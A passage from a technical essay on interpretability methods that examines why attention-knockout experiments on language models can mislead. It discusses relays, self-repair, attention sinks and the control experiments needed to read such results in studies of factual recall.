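With only the first block, the second and third models look the same, and in both the answer appears not to depend on the subject. The last column gives the upper limit against which to judge the other two columns. Niwa and colleagues used a similar design for the year in dated prompts, but most knockout studies block only the direct route from the subject.

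Only positions between the subject and the last position can act as relays, so the wording of the prompt determines how many are possible. "Siemiatycze is located in the country of" has five such positions. "The mother tongue of Pietro Mennea is" has none, because the name ends just before the last position, so an all-layer block on this prompt closes every route from the subject to the last position. Comparing the two kinds of prompt would be an easy first test for relays, although the prompts also differ in other ways.

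#### Evidence from relation words

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) provides the most direct evidence for relays in factual recall. They studied Pythia language models with prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". For each attention head at the last position, they calculated how much what it read from each group of tokens raised the logit of every word in the vocabulary.

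In the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, one attention head attended only to the relation words, yet it raised the score for "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. The researchers suspected that information about the player had already moved to the relation words. When they blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head raised the same set of sports for every player. Losing the player-specific content in this way is good evidence that the information reached the head through the relation words. The experiment covers only one head, though, and doesn't show how much the final prediction relied on it.

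The researchers also ran a broader test in the 2.8-billion-parameter version, using six heads and three prompts per head. They blocked all relation tokens except the last from reading the subject, then ranked the correct answer among the words supported by what each head read from the relation tokens. The average rank worsened from 1,278 to 1,446.

That average is misleading because nearly all of the change comes from one head on the prompt about the Taj Mahal, where the answer was already far from the top and fell from rank 22,594 to 25,454. Without that case, the average worsens by only about 9 places, and the median change over all 18 cases is 2. The rank got worse in eleven cases, stayed the same in four and improved in three. A few changes are striking. For example, on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Italy" fell 77 places from first in one head's output.

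Relation words sometimes hold the answer, but these ranks don't show that relays generally carry much of the answer. The test may also understate the effect. The last token could still read the name, and Chughtai and colleagues count that token among the relation tokens.

Another result from Geva and colleagues is consistent with relays but doesn't require them. They checked whether the output of any attention layer at the last position had the model's final answer as its top word. In GPT-2, this happened for 68.2% of prompts in the ordinary run and for 30.2% when attention from the last position to the subject was blocked. Relays could have supplied some of those answers, but the model could have predicted others from the relation alone, such as "piano" after "playing the".

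#### A case with hundreds of possible relays

Vision-language models turn an image into many tokens, which makes relays harder to rule out. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 yes/no items, with the question either before or after the image. It blocked the answer position from reading the question at all 36 layers.

| Blocked from the answer position | Question before image | Question after image |
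|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 points | −5.6 points |
| Image | −9.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Random text of the same size | +0.4 points | −0.8 points |

Accuracy with the question last was only 58.8% to begin with. If guessing gets half the items right, that is less than 9 points above chance, and the fall of 5.6 points removed more than half of that margin.

The researchers conclude that the model computes its answer from the question only when the question comes after the image. They also note that the block stops only direct reading of the question, whose content can still arrive through the tokens in between. When the question comes first, those are the image tokens, and the study shows that the question changes them. Compared with the vectors for the image shown alone, the image tokens' vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.91 when the question comes last and 0.86 when it comes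 first.

The image edges that mattered in the question-first prompts could therefore have carried information about the question too. The near-zero effect in the first row shows that the model doesn't need to read an early question directly. To show that the model doesn't use the question at all, the researchers would also have to block the image tokens from reading it.

### When several contributions add up

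Blocking one route may do little because that route supplies only a small part of the support for the answer. Chughtai and colleagues argue that models generally recall facts by adding up contributions from several parts, none of which is enough alone. Their main evidence comes from 106 prompts covering ten relations in Pythia-2.8B.

The attention heads at the last position can be sorted by where their support for the answer comes from. Subject heads get more than ten times as much of it from the subject as from the relation, relation heads show the reverse, and mixed heads draw on both.

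- **Subject heads** raise words associated with the subject, whatever the prompt asks. One raised "basketball" even for "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- **Relation heads** raise many words of the requested kind, such as sports in general, with little regard for the subject.
- **Mixed heads** do both at once.
- **MLPs** at the last position mostly behave like relation heads.

Leaving out some components that work against the answer, these supply 18%, 24%, 27% and 30% of its logit respectively.

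The paper illustrates the idea with a test of whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "false" always gets 1.5. "True" scores higher than "false" only when both circuits contribute, so removing either one gives the wrong answer for every multiple of 6. A sum can therefore act like an AND gate when a decision depends on it.

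The same reasoning applies to blocking the subject, which in this account removes the subject heads' contribution and part of the mixed heads' contribution, together at most 45% of the logit of "basketball". But the relation heads and MLPs support tennis and golf about as much as basketball, so the block removes most of what favours basketball over other sports. The probability of "basketball" can therefore fall steeply even though more than half of its logit remains. A large fall doesn't show that most of the support for an answer came from the subject.

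If several contributions raise the same answer above the same competitors, removing one may have very little effect. The researchers tested this by cutting the direct path from each group of components to the output. They reported the average loss, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The results for three of the relations, converted back into typical probabilities, are as follows.

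| Prompt | Nothing removed | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plays the sport of" | 51% | 45% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| "is in the country of" | 60% | 17% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| "has the primary macronutrient of" | 20% | 1% | 17% | 7% | 1% |

The subject heads extract the right sport, but removing them barely affects the sport prompts, probably because the mixed heads extract it too. Of the ten heads that contributed most to these prompts, seven were mixed and only two were subject heads. For the country prompts, four were mixed and four were subject heads, and removing the subject heads did much more harm.

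Compensation by later heads or MLPs does not explain the small effect on sports. The researchers cut only the direct path to the output, so every other component received the same inputs as before and could not compensate. They chose this method because earlier work had found that ordinary ablations cause such compensation.

Attention knockout would stop both the subject heads and the mixed heads from reading the name, so it should cause a larger drop on the sport prompts than the one from 51% to 45% in the table.

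### Backup inside an attention head

Masking can also trigger a form of backup within the head itself, because the softmax gives the blocked position's weight to the other positions. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

In their example, a head reads three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values there are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Masking either of the first two positions alone moves all the weight to the other, so the output is still 1. Masking both moves the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

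Suppose the first two positions are "Music" and "owned", and "owned" has already picked up the relevant information from "Music". Blocking "by" from reading "Music" would then automatically raise the attention weight on "owned". This increase doesn't require a later layer to respond to the block or the head to have a special backup function.

Value zeroing can expose this kind of backup because it leaves the attention weights unchanged. Setting the value at "Music" to zero would halve the output to 0.5, while masking leaves it at 1. If value zeroing causes clear harm and masking does not, a good candidate explanation is that another position holds similar content.

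Gradients miss the problem as well. Write z for the answer's logit, a(j) for the score of position j, s(j) for its weight after the softmax, and g(j) for how much z changes per unit of that weight. Then:

∂z/∂a(j) = s(j) · sum over k of s(k) · [g(j) − g(k)]

If every position with substantial attention weight is equally useful, the differences g(j) − g(k) are close to zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the score. So when blocking an edge has little effect, a small gradient can't confirm that the edge is unimportant.

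To see whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues looked for heads in which several positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal usefulness. They found such cases in every input, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, masking the two highest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of masking each alone.

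The counts are hard to interpret because one input involves many heads, layers and positions, and the researchers chose the thresholds only to get a set they could count. Their tasks, such as checking claims and classifying sentiment, also differ from completing a factual prompt. The mechanism follows from the mathematics of the softmax, but it is an open question how often it hides the subject's contribution in a knockout study.

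### When later components compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the best-known form of self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*. Studying factual recall, they found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. They also found that late MLPs work against the model's top prediction, so removing support for an answer can also reduce the opposition to it.

McGrath and colleagues found such backup even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might be expected to produce backup.

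#### How much comes back

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced that output with what the same head produced on unrelated text. If nothing else changed in response, the logit would fall by about the direct effect. For example, if a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.3.

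One experiment removed individual attention heads from Pythia-1B over a million tokens, and was repeated on other models, including versions of GPT-2 and Llama. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the loss (self-repair), but usually only in part, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose.

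Part of the effect comes from layer normalization, which divides the running vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the normalization scales up everything that remains. If S is the divisor in the ordinary run and S′ the divisor after the removal, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head adds 0.5 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so normalization restores more than half of the 0.5 lost. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication.

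The scaling also applies to competing answers, which matters for a score based on probability. If the runner-up has a logit of 11, it rises to 11.22 while the correct token falls to 14.79. The margin drops from 4 to 3.57, so most of the 0.5 is still missing. Normalization therefore hides less of the damage in knockout scores than you would expect from the 30%.

Repair also comes from MLP neurons that normally oppose an earlier component. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

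Attention knockout limits some forms of backup because it blocks the subject edges in all heads within the window, so a second head in the same layers can't read the subject instead. Heads above the window still can, and relays may remain open. Normalization and MLPs can respond even when the block covers all layers, but they can only use information that has already reached "by". If every route from the subject is blocked, no self-repair can recover which company the prompt named. This is another reason to include a test that blocks the direct route and the relays together.

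#### Finding the backup

A study of a simpler task shows how well backup can hide an important component. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Earlier research had identified three heads that help produce "Mary" and eight others that take over when those three are missing.

Removing the three main heads reduced the margin of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

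The researchers also removed the main heads while holding the backup heads at their ordinary outputs. This took away a further 0.57 of the margin, which is strong evidence that the backup heads' response was helping to preserve the answer. Normalization explains only a small part of that response, since the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth when the researchers held the normalization divisor fixed.

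To find backup components without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each candidate, first in the intact model and then after removing the main components. The candidates whose effect grows most are the likely backups. The same comparison would work for attention edges. In the invented model where either route is enough, blocking the relays causes no drop while the direct route is open, but a drop of 6 once it is closed.

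The method identified the eight known backup heads well, but its scores agreed much less closely with measured repair in a wider set of tests. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases, with an average of only 0.12. None of these tests involved recalling a stored fact, so they show what backup can do but not how much of it a factual prompt will trigger.

### Backup or counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a component credited with "repair" was usually opposing the signal all along, rather than becoming active when another component failed. On their account, removing the signal also removes this opposition.

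Suppose the subject edge adds 5 to the margin of "Apple", and a later neuron subtracts 0.4 for every 1 the edge adds. The net effect is 5 − 2 = 3. Blocking the edge removes both amounts, so the margin falls by 3. Someone who expected a fall of 5 would report 2 units of self-repair, even though no part of the model has started doing anything new.

An all-or-nothing ablation can't distinguish such a counterweight from a backup that switches on, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried 53% to 57% of its preference for the correct answer. They then changed those neurons' values in steps, from their values on a statement to their values on its opposite, and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed at each step.

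If λ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 when the signal favours neither verdict and −1 when it is fully reversed, the contribution of a later component r roughly follows a straight line:

contribution(r) = own(r) + γ(r) · λ

A component is a counterweight if its slope γ is negative. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could affect, 52 were counterweights, 16 moved in the same direction as the signal, and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at held-out values, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation.

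This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair in this task is proportional and always present, but it is narrower than the paper's general claim. The researchers studied one task at one answer position and chose components whose weights were visibly linked to words for truth or falsehood. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same kind of line.

The name-task results of Gong and colleagues can fit either explanation. The backup heads became more active as the researchers removed more of the three main heads, which could be a proportional response. The backup heads also contributed 0.57 in the ordinary run, so as a group they were not simply switched off.

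When a small knockout effect is due to a true backup, the edge would matter much more if the backup were absent. A fall of 3 caused by a counterweight, however, accurately measures the edge's net effect in the ordinary model. Information worth 5 units crossed the edge in both cases, so a small effect is not evidence that little crossed. A graded version of knockout, which weakens the subject's contribution in steps, could help distinguish a backup from a counterweight.

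### What an edge is necessary for

Edin and colleagues borrow an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would be fatal. Stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so neither seems responsible when judged alone. To see their effect, you have to stop both.

Whether an edge is necessary therefore depends on which other routes are open. In the model where either route is enough, the direct route is unnecessary while the relays are open and necessary once they are closed. Anyone reporting a knockout result should state which other routes remained open. A flat curve for "by" and "Music" means that the model can do without this reading at these layers as long as everything else works normally.

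Geva and colleagues reply that an edge is still critical if blocking it does harm despite leakage. Within these terms the reply is sound, because the harm occurred with every other route open, as they are when the model runs normally. Backup, like leakage, would tend to make the measured fall smaller, so it can't explain the fall.

Rushing and Nanda also defend ablation studies in general, arguing that a few components usually matter far more than the rest and so still stand out even if repair hides a good part of their effect. This works when repair is partial, but they warn that it can be complete on some narrow sets of prompts, and that uneven repair can lead researchers to misjudge borderline components.

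Neither defence supports conclusions about where information does *not* move, and neither helps much with comparing the sizes of effects. If blocking the subject does more harm than blocking the relation, the subject may supply more information, or the model may have better backup for the relation. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between two models, or between two ranges of layers in one model. The lowest point of a curve shows where the model is least able to do without the blocked edges, but most of the information may cross elsewhere.

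## When blocking does great harm: lost information or general damage

A sharp fall in the probability of "Apple" can also have more than one cause. The block may have kept necessary information from "Beats Music" from reaching the position "by", or it may have disrupted the computation at "by" in a way that would hurt almost any prediction. The fall supports a direct route from the subject only if lost information caused it.

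Several side effects could make that premise false. Masking raises the weights on the remaining positions, so the layers above receive a vector at "by" that may be unlike any they processed in training. The blocked positions may include an attention sink, such as the first token. Some blocks also cover more positions than others, since the relation set has two positions in "Beats Music is owned by" but five in "Siemiatycze is located in the country of".

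### What a sink does in the softmax

The softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, and lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the weights. A head therefore has to put its weight somewhere, even when no position in the prompt holds anything it can use. In many models, such a head puts most of its weight on the first token. If the value vector there is small, the head adds almost nothing to the running vector.

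Suppose an idle head at "by" gives a weight of 0.90 to the first token, which has no effect on the answer, and 0.10 to the other positions. At full weight, those other positions would lower the logit of "Apple" by 3, so the head ordinarily lowers it by 0.3. If we block the head from attending to the first token, the other positions get all the weight and the head lowers the logit by 3. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads in each layer, so a nine-layer window covers 225 heads, and the block may activate many idle heads at once. The harm then comes from what these heads add, since the first token supplied almost nothing.

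Two results fit this explanation. Endy and colleagues found that blocking the first token did substantial harm in GPT-2 but not in the Mamba models, which have no softmax over positions. In the Llama 3 and Mistral variants, blocking it had the largest effect in the final layers.

Geva and colleagues also tested what the last position, "by", can get from the first position alone. When they blocked it from attending to anything else, the attention layers had the final answer as their top word for a negligible share of the prompts (0% in both GPT-2 and GPT-J). The first position may still supply something useful, but it doesn't supply the answer by itself.

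### How much of the 2023 effect comes from the first token

The second version of the 2023 experiment, which left the first token always readable, shows how much that token matters.

| Effect on the answer's probability | First token blocked with its set | First token always readable |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, largest fall | up to 60% | up to 40% |
| Relation in GPT-J, layers 5 to 20 | about 20% | under 5% |

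Up to a third of the largest subject effect may therefore have come from blocking the first token. The share could be much higher for some prompts, because leaving the first token readable changes the subject block only when the prompt starts with the subject. Suppose, for example, that half of the prompts do, and that the largest fall occurs in the same window whether or not the first token is readable. With the first token blocked, the probability might fall by 80% in those prompts and by 40% in the others, an average of 60%. With the first token readable, it would fall by 40% in both groups, so half of the effect in the subject-first prompts would come from the first token.

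But 40% may underestimate the subject's effect. When a prompt opens with a one-token subject, leaving the first token readable leaves the whole subject unblocked. Any such prompts pull the average towards zero. Longer names cause less trouble, because the last token is usually the one that matters. The two figures are best treated as a rough range for the effect, because blocking the first token inflates the upper one and unblocked subjects may reduce the lower one.

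The relation result in GPT-J is less ambiguous. At least three quarters of the effect in layers 5 to 20 disappears when the first token stays readable, so that effect is poor evidence that the last position needs the relation words at those layers. The early relation dip remains in both models.

#### Sinks that were safe to block

Blocking a sink doesn't always do harm. In the model that Suharitdamrong and colleagues studied most closely, the last position's attention to the video rises sharply at layer 31 and stays high through the final layer. Most of this rise is attention to a few tokens, usually ones that come first in a video frame. Their vectors are much larger than most other tokens' and peak in the same dimensions as those of the sinks in the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of the input.

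Blocking the last position from reading any video token from layer 31 onward left accuracy unchanged at 42.24%. The heavy attention was therefore not evidence that the model needed video information at those layers.

This seems to conflict with the first-token result, but the mask left the sinks in the system prompt readable, so idle heads could have moved their attention there. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than probability. Blocking both groups of sinks and measuring probability would help show which explanation is right.

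Researchers can also design a block to keep a sink available. When *How Language Models Process Negation* disables attention in a layer, it leaves the first token and the current token readable, aiming to keep the model in a "relatively reasonable domain".

### Vectors the model never met in training

Blocking edges can produce an unfamiliar vector even when no sink is involved. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate the general problem with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the vectors a layer normally receives lie within a distance of 1 from a central point, and two of them, measured from that point, are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An intervention that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the normal range because it is 1.41 from the center.

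Grant and colleagues found such shifts in three common kinds of intervention, none of which was attention knockout. They call a shift harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that are inactive in ordinary runs. Whether a shift is a problem depends on the claim. If blocking the subject edges produces an unfamiliar vector at "by", those edges are still critical, but the shift could undermine the claim that critical information crosses them.

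Measuring how unusual the vectors are may not show whether blocking removed information or caused general damage. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted artificial pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts in ordinary runs, so the researchers could tell when an intervention succeeded because it had activated one. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance from normal vectors did worse than chance at identifying these cases.

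A better test was to hold later neurons within their normal ranges and see how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well if the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but less reliably if only the combination of their values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons.

That is only partly reassuring for knockout. Liu and Chen studied interventions meant to produce a particular alternative answer, whereas a knockout usually counts as effective if it makes the right answer less likely. There are far more ways to make the right answer less likely than to produce a chosen alternative, so harm to the prediction is weaker evidence of a specific mechanism.

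*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes the harm of deleting information from the harm of "spoofing", or giving later parts of the model inconsistent information. To reduce spoofing, it replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. A similar test for factual recall would replace what a head reads from "Beats Music" with one constant used for every subject. If "Apple" still became much less likely, spoofing would be a weaker explanation.

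### Are localised effects enough?

Endy and colleagues concede that knockout is an unnatural intervention, so any change in probability could be due to the intervention itself. They reply that its effects are confined to certain layers, which suggests that specific information is missing. They reason that a block that simply disrupted the model should do harm in whichever layers it was applied.

This reply is somewhat convincing. The subject and relation dips occur at different layers in GPT-2, so anyone who attributes the harm to generally fragile layers would have to explain why the layers fragile to one block are less fragile to the other.

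But disruption can also be concentrated at certain layers. Masking disturbs a head in proportion to the attention it removes, and heads attend to different positions at different layers. If many heads attend to the subject around layer 30, blocking the subject will disturb them most there, whether or not they carry useful information. A convincing control should therefore remove a similar amount of attention at the same layers.

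The test in which Geva and colleagues left one token of the name readable is close to a matched control, but it matches only the number of blocked edges, not the attention they received.

The check for the final answer in the attention outputs shows why a control is needed. Each figure is the share of prompts for which the answer ranked first in at least one layer.

| Blocked from the last position | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
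|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Subject positions | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All other positions, including the last | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| The last position only | 39.4% | 46.7% |

In GPT-2, blocking the subject lowers the share by 38 points, and stopping the last position from attending to itself lowers it by 29. In GPT-J, the falls are 49 and 30 points. Attention from "by" to itself may be useful to the model, so not all of the 29 or 30 points should be counted as general damage. Still, the 38-point fall alone is weak evidence about the subject, because a different block causes a fall about three-quarters as large. The difference between the two blocks is clearer in GPT-J, at 19 points compared with 9 in GPT-2.

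The evidence against general damage is stronger when blocking can also make the correct answer more likely. Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested this in a task where a model matched images to sounds and answered with an option letter. Blocking the last position from reading the correct option's letter made the correct answer less likely, while blocking it from reading the incorrect options' letters made the correct answer more likely. General damage should have lowered the probability in both cases.

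### A controlled design: names against descriptions

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) provides a good example of how to test for general damage, although it doesn't study factual recall. Its model, Laya, is a bidirectional encoder, so every position can attend to both earlier and later ones. Given a text, a question and a list of options, Laya picks an option without generating text.

Each option has a name and a description. For a message about a double charge, the options might be "billing: problems with payments", "technical: software faults" and "other: anything else". The researchers moved each name to the next description, so "billing" labelled software faults. A model that follows the descriptions would then pick "other: problems with payments", while one that takes the shortcut of following the name would pick "billing: software faults".

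Laya puts a marker token before each option and calculates the option's score from the vector at that marker. A version that the researchers had trained further took the shortcut on 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking each marker from reading its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28, numbered from 0, reduced this to 16.2%. Accuracy with the names in their proper places went from 90.3% to 90.0%.

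The researchers also blocked other edges in the same layers. The first two columns of results cover the 160 questions in the two sets of options reserved for testing, and the last column covers all 320.

| Blocked from each marker | Follows the moved name | Follows the right description | Accuracy with proper names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 23.1% | 90.3% |
| Its own name | 19.4% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
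| Its own description | 90.6% | 3.8% | 88.4% |
| The question | 75.0% | 23.1% | 90.9% |
| The text to classify | 76.2% | 21.9% | 90.3% |
| The other options | 71.9% | 25.0% | 90.3% |

Blocking the name and blocking the description push the model in opposite directions. With the name blocked, the model picked the right description 77.5% of the time, in questions with three or five options. If the block had only damaged the model, its answers should have moved towards guessing.

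The control blocks also test whether the harm depends on how much attention is removed. In the middle layers, an average of 27.4% of the markers' attention went to the question. Only about 12% went to their own names, even in the six layers where names received the most. Blocking the question therefore removed more attention in total than blocking the names, but it had almost no effect. In this model, at least, the amount of attention removed doesn't explain the result.

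#### The same block with and without a second source

With proper names, accuracy can stay the same even if the model loses information, because the name and description support the same option and the model can answer from either one. Khan and colleagues therefore deleted the descriptions and repeated the knockout on all 951 questions.

| Name edges blocked in | Accuracy with descriptions | Accuracy without descriptions |
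|---|---|---|
| No layers | 86.4% | 83.8% |
| Layers 14 to 17 | 86.5% | 61.5% |
| All layers | 86.3% | 12.7% |

Blocking the names in all 28 layers did almost no harm when the input included the descriptions, but reduced accuracy to 12.7% when it didn't. The most natural explanation is that the block cut off access to the names and left the rest of the computation mostly working. The two kinds of input differ in other ways too, but general damage to the decision should have lowered accuracy on both.

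Another experiment in the study caused broad damage. Setting the outputs of the 80 heads with the largest effect on the shortcut to their averages reduced the shortcut on the reserved questions from 75.0% to 29.4%, but it also reduced accuracy with proper names from 90.3% to 41.9%. Those heads therefore did more than read names, and measuring only the shortcut would have made the intervention look successful.

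#### Smaller blocks and a second method

Khan and colleagues also blocked the name edges one layer at a time, because a four-layer window might do harm simply by removing so many edges at once. The largest effect came from blocking layer 16, which lowered the shortcut rate by 41.2 points, compared with 50.7 for the window of layers 14 to 17. Damage from masking several layers together therefore can't account for most of the effect.

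Activation patching gave evidence for the same layers. The researchers copied the markers' vectors from a run with proper names into a run with moved names, and measured how much of the correct option's lead this restored. Before layer 13, copying restored less than 5%. On the reserved questions, it restored 14% at layer 15 and 70% at layer 16. Copying the vectors of the name tokens worked well up to layer 15 and less and less after that, as expected if the information had already moved from the names to the markers.

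Patching is an imperfect check because it can also produce combinations of vectors that don't occur in a normal run. But it doesn't change the attention mask, and the vectors it copies come from a normal run, so patching and knockout are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same layer.

The evidence is limited because a language model wrote all the questions and the study covers one family of models. Khan and colleagues also warn that a different form of ablation might shift the layer boundaries by a layer or two.

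### Choosing on one set, testing on another

Testing many windows makes a large effect more likely to appear by chance, and the largest measured effect will tend to be an overestimate. Khan and colleagues used two sets of options (departments and topics) to select components and reserved two others (hardware failures and sentiment) to test them. On the reserved questions, the name block in layers 14 to 17 lowered the shortcut rate by 55.6 points, with a 95% interval of 48.1 to 63.1. An effect that large is very unlikely to be an accident of selection.

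This model was trained on all four sets of options, so the split tests only whether layers chosen using some sets also work for the others. The researchers also trained a model without the two reserved sets, and the same block lowered its shortcut rate from 64.4% to 17.5% over all 320 questions.

They wrote down numerical predictions before running the experiments, and 9 of the 12 failed. For example, they expected the markers to read the names in layers 0 to 7, but blocking there changed the shortcut rate by at most 0.6 points. So they had not assumed the location of the effect in advance, although no third party time-stamped the predictions.

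Control edges need the same care. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses items culturally associated with one of two identities named in the prompt. It blocks attention from the associated identity to the item and, as a control, from the other identity to the item. To test whether the selected heads matter more than others in the same layers, it also repeats the main block in 100 random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads from those layers.

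### Repaired answers and broken answers

General damage can easily turn a right answer into a wrong one, but it should rarely do the reverse. *Back to the Question* uses this difference. It gives a model one relevant image and five irrelevant ones, then blocks attention in layers 9 to 17. For each knockout, the researchers counted how many wrong answers caused by the irrelevant images became right, and how many right answers became wrong.

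| Block | Errors repaired (of 2,323) | Right answers broken (of 4,118) |
|---|---|---|
| All text from reading irrelevant images | 47% | 5% |
| Everything from reading irrelevant images | 56% | 5% |
| Images from reading what comes before them | 10% | 57% |
| Answer position from reading irrelevant images | 3% | 2% |

The first block repaired about 1,090 answers and broke about 200. An answer counted as right only if the model chose it in every rotation of the options, so chance probably explains few of the repairs. The third block repaired about 230 answers and broke more than 2,300, so counting only repairs would have missed most of its effect.

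Adding images also makes the input longer, which could itself cause errors. To test this, the researchers replaced the irrelevant images with black ones of the same size. Across three models, accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points with five black images and 13.3 points with five real ones, so most of the loss came from what the images showed.

The third block repaired 10% of the errors overall, but this average can mislead because the rate ranged from 4% to 53% across test sets. Giving each test set equal weight raises the average to 20%.

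The same problem affects the curves for factual recall. An average fall of 60% could mean that every prompt lost 60% of its probability, or that 60% of the prompts lost nearly everything and the rest lost nothing. In the second case, the model might use two different routes. Khan and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by plotting all their questions. The whole distribution shifted, and the option with the moved name went from a median lead of 12.2 logits before the name block to trailing by 22.4 afterwards.

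An interval around the average indicates how precisely the study measured that average, and it can be narrow even if prompts respond very differently.

The scale of the score can also create false differences. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) divides the change in the answer's average log probability by the size of the original value. A fall from −0.1 to −0.2 then counts as −100%, while an equal fall from −2.0 to −2.1 counts as −5%. According to the paper, its effect sizes can be compared within a panel of a figure but not across panels.

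### Controls for a study of factual recall

No single control rules out every kind of general damage, but a study of prompts like "Beats Music is owned by" could combine several.

1. **Keep the sink readable.** Put the same start marker before every prompt and never block it. Check that the heads do attend to it, and report what happens when it is the only token blocked.

2. **Block a second subject.** In "Unlike YouTube Music, Beats Music is owned by", the experimenter can block either company. The names have similar forms, but only one should determine the answer. The study should also report how much attention each block removes, because "by" may attend less to YouTube Music.

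3. **Leave the other weights unchanged.** Repeat the experiment by subtracting what "by" reads from the subject, or by replacing it with an average over many subjects. If the dip appears only with masking, the rise in the other weights is a likely cause.

4. **Look at what replaces the answer.** If "Google" and "Sony" gain probability when "Apple" loses it, the model still has the relation and has lost track of the subject. If unrelated words gain instead, the damage is broader.

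5. **Supply the answer elsewhere.** Put "Apple bought the company in 2014." before the prompt and run the same block. If the probability of "Apple" still collapses, the loss of subject information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The experimenter should first check that the model uses the added sentence.

6. **Include prompts that the model gets wrong.** Count how many answers each block repairs and how many it breaks, and show the results for individual prompts along with the average.

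7. **Separate selection from testing.** Choose the window on some relations, such as owners and capitals, and test it on others. Compute the intervals by resampling whole relations, because prompts about the same relation are likely to respond in similar ways.

8. **Check the layers by patching.** Swap in vectors from "YouTube Music is owned by" at the subject positions, one layer at a time. If "by" reads the subject in the window that knockout identified, the swap should change the answer before that window and have little effect after it.

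## Carrying, containing and storing a fact

Even a well-controlled knockout supports only the claim that something the answer depends on passes from "Beats Music" to "by" in the blocked layers. Papers on factual recall often also make two other claims. One is that a vector contains the fact, meaning that "Apple" can be recovered from it. The other is that certain weights store the fact, meaning that they link Beats Music to Apple whatever the prompt is.

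Each claim can be true while the other two are false, as in these three invented cases for a 48-layer model.

| Case | Carried: the last position needs to read the company's name in layers 20–28 | Contained: the vector at the company's name holds "Apple" | Stored: weights in layers 1–28 link the company to Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beats Music is owned by". A head copies the company's identity to "by" at layer 25, and an MLP at layer 40 supplies the owner. | Yes | No | No |
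| "Apple bought Zorbel. The capital of France is". The vector at "Zorbel", a made-up company, picks up the buyer from the text. | No | Yes | No |
| "The capital of France is". The MLP at layer 12 links Beats Music to Apple, but this prompt doesn't activate the link. | No | No | Yes |

In the first case, knockout produces a dip around layer 25, even though the vector at "Music" never points to "Apple" and the link is in layer 40. In the second, blocking the last position from reading "Zorbel" does not affect the prediction of "Paris". In the third, there is no company name to block. Knockout therefore directly tests only the property in the first column.

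Saying that a vector contains a fact only means something relative to a method of reading the fact out, and the method has to be simple enough that it doesn't supply the fact itself. Anyone with an encyclopedia could work out that Apple owns Beats Music from a vector that only identifies Beats Music, but the fact would come from the encyclopedia.

### What a blocked edge was carrying

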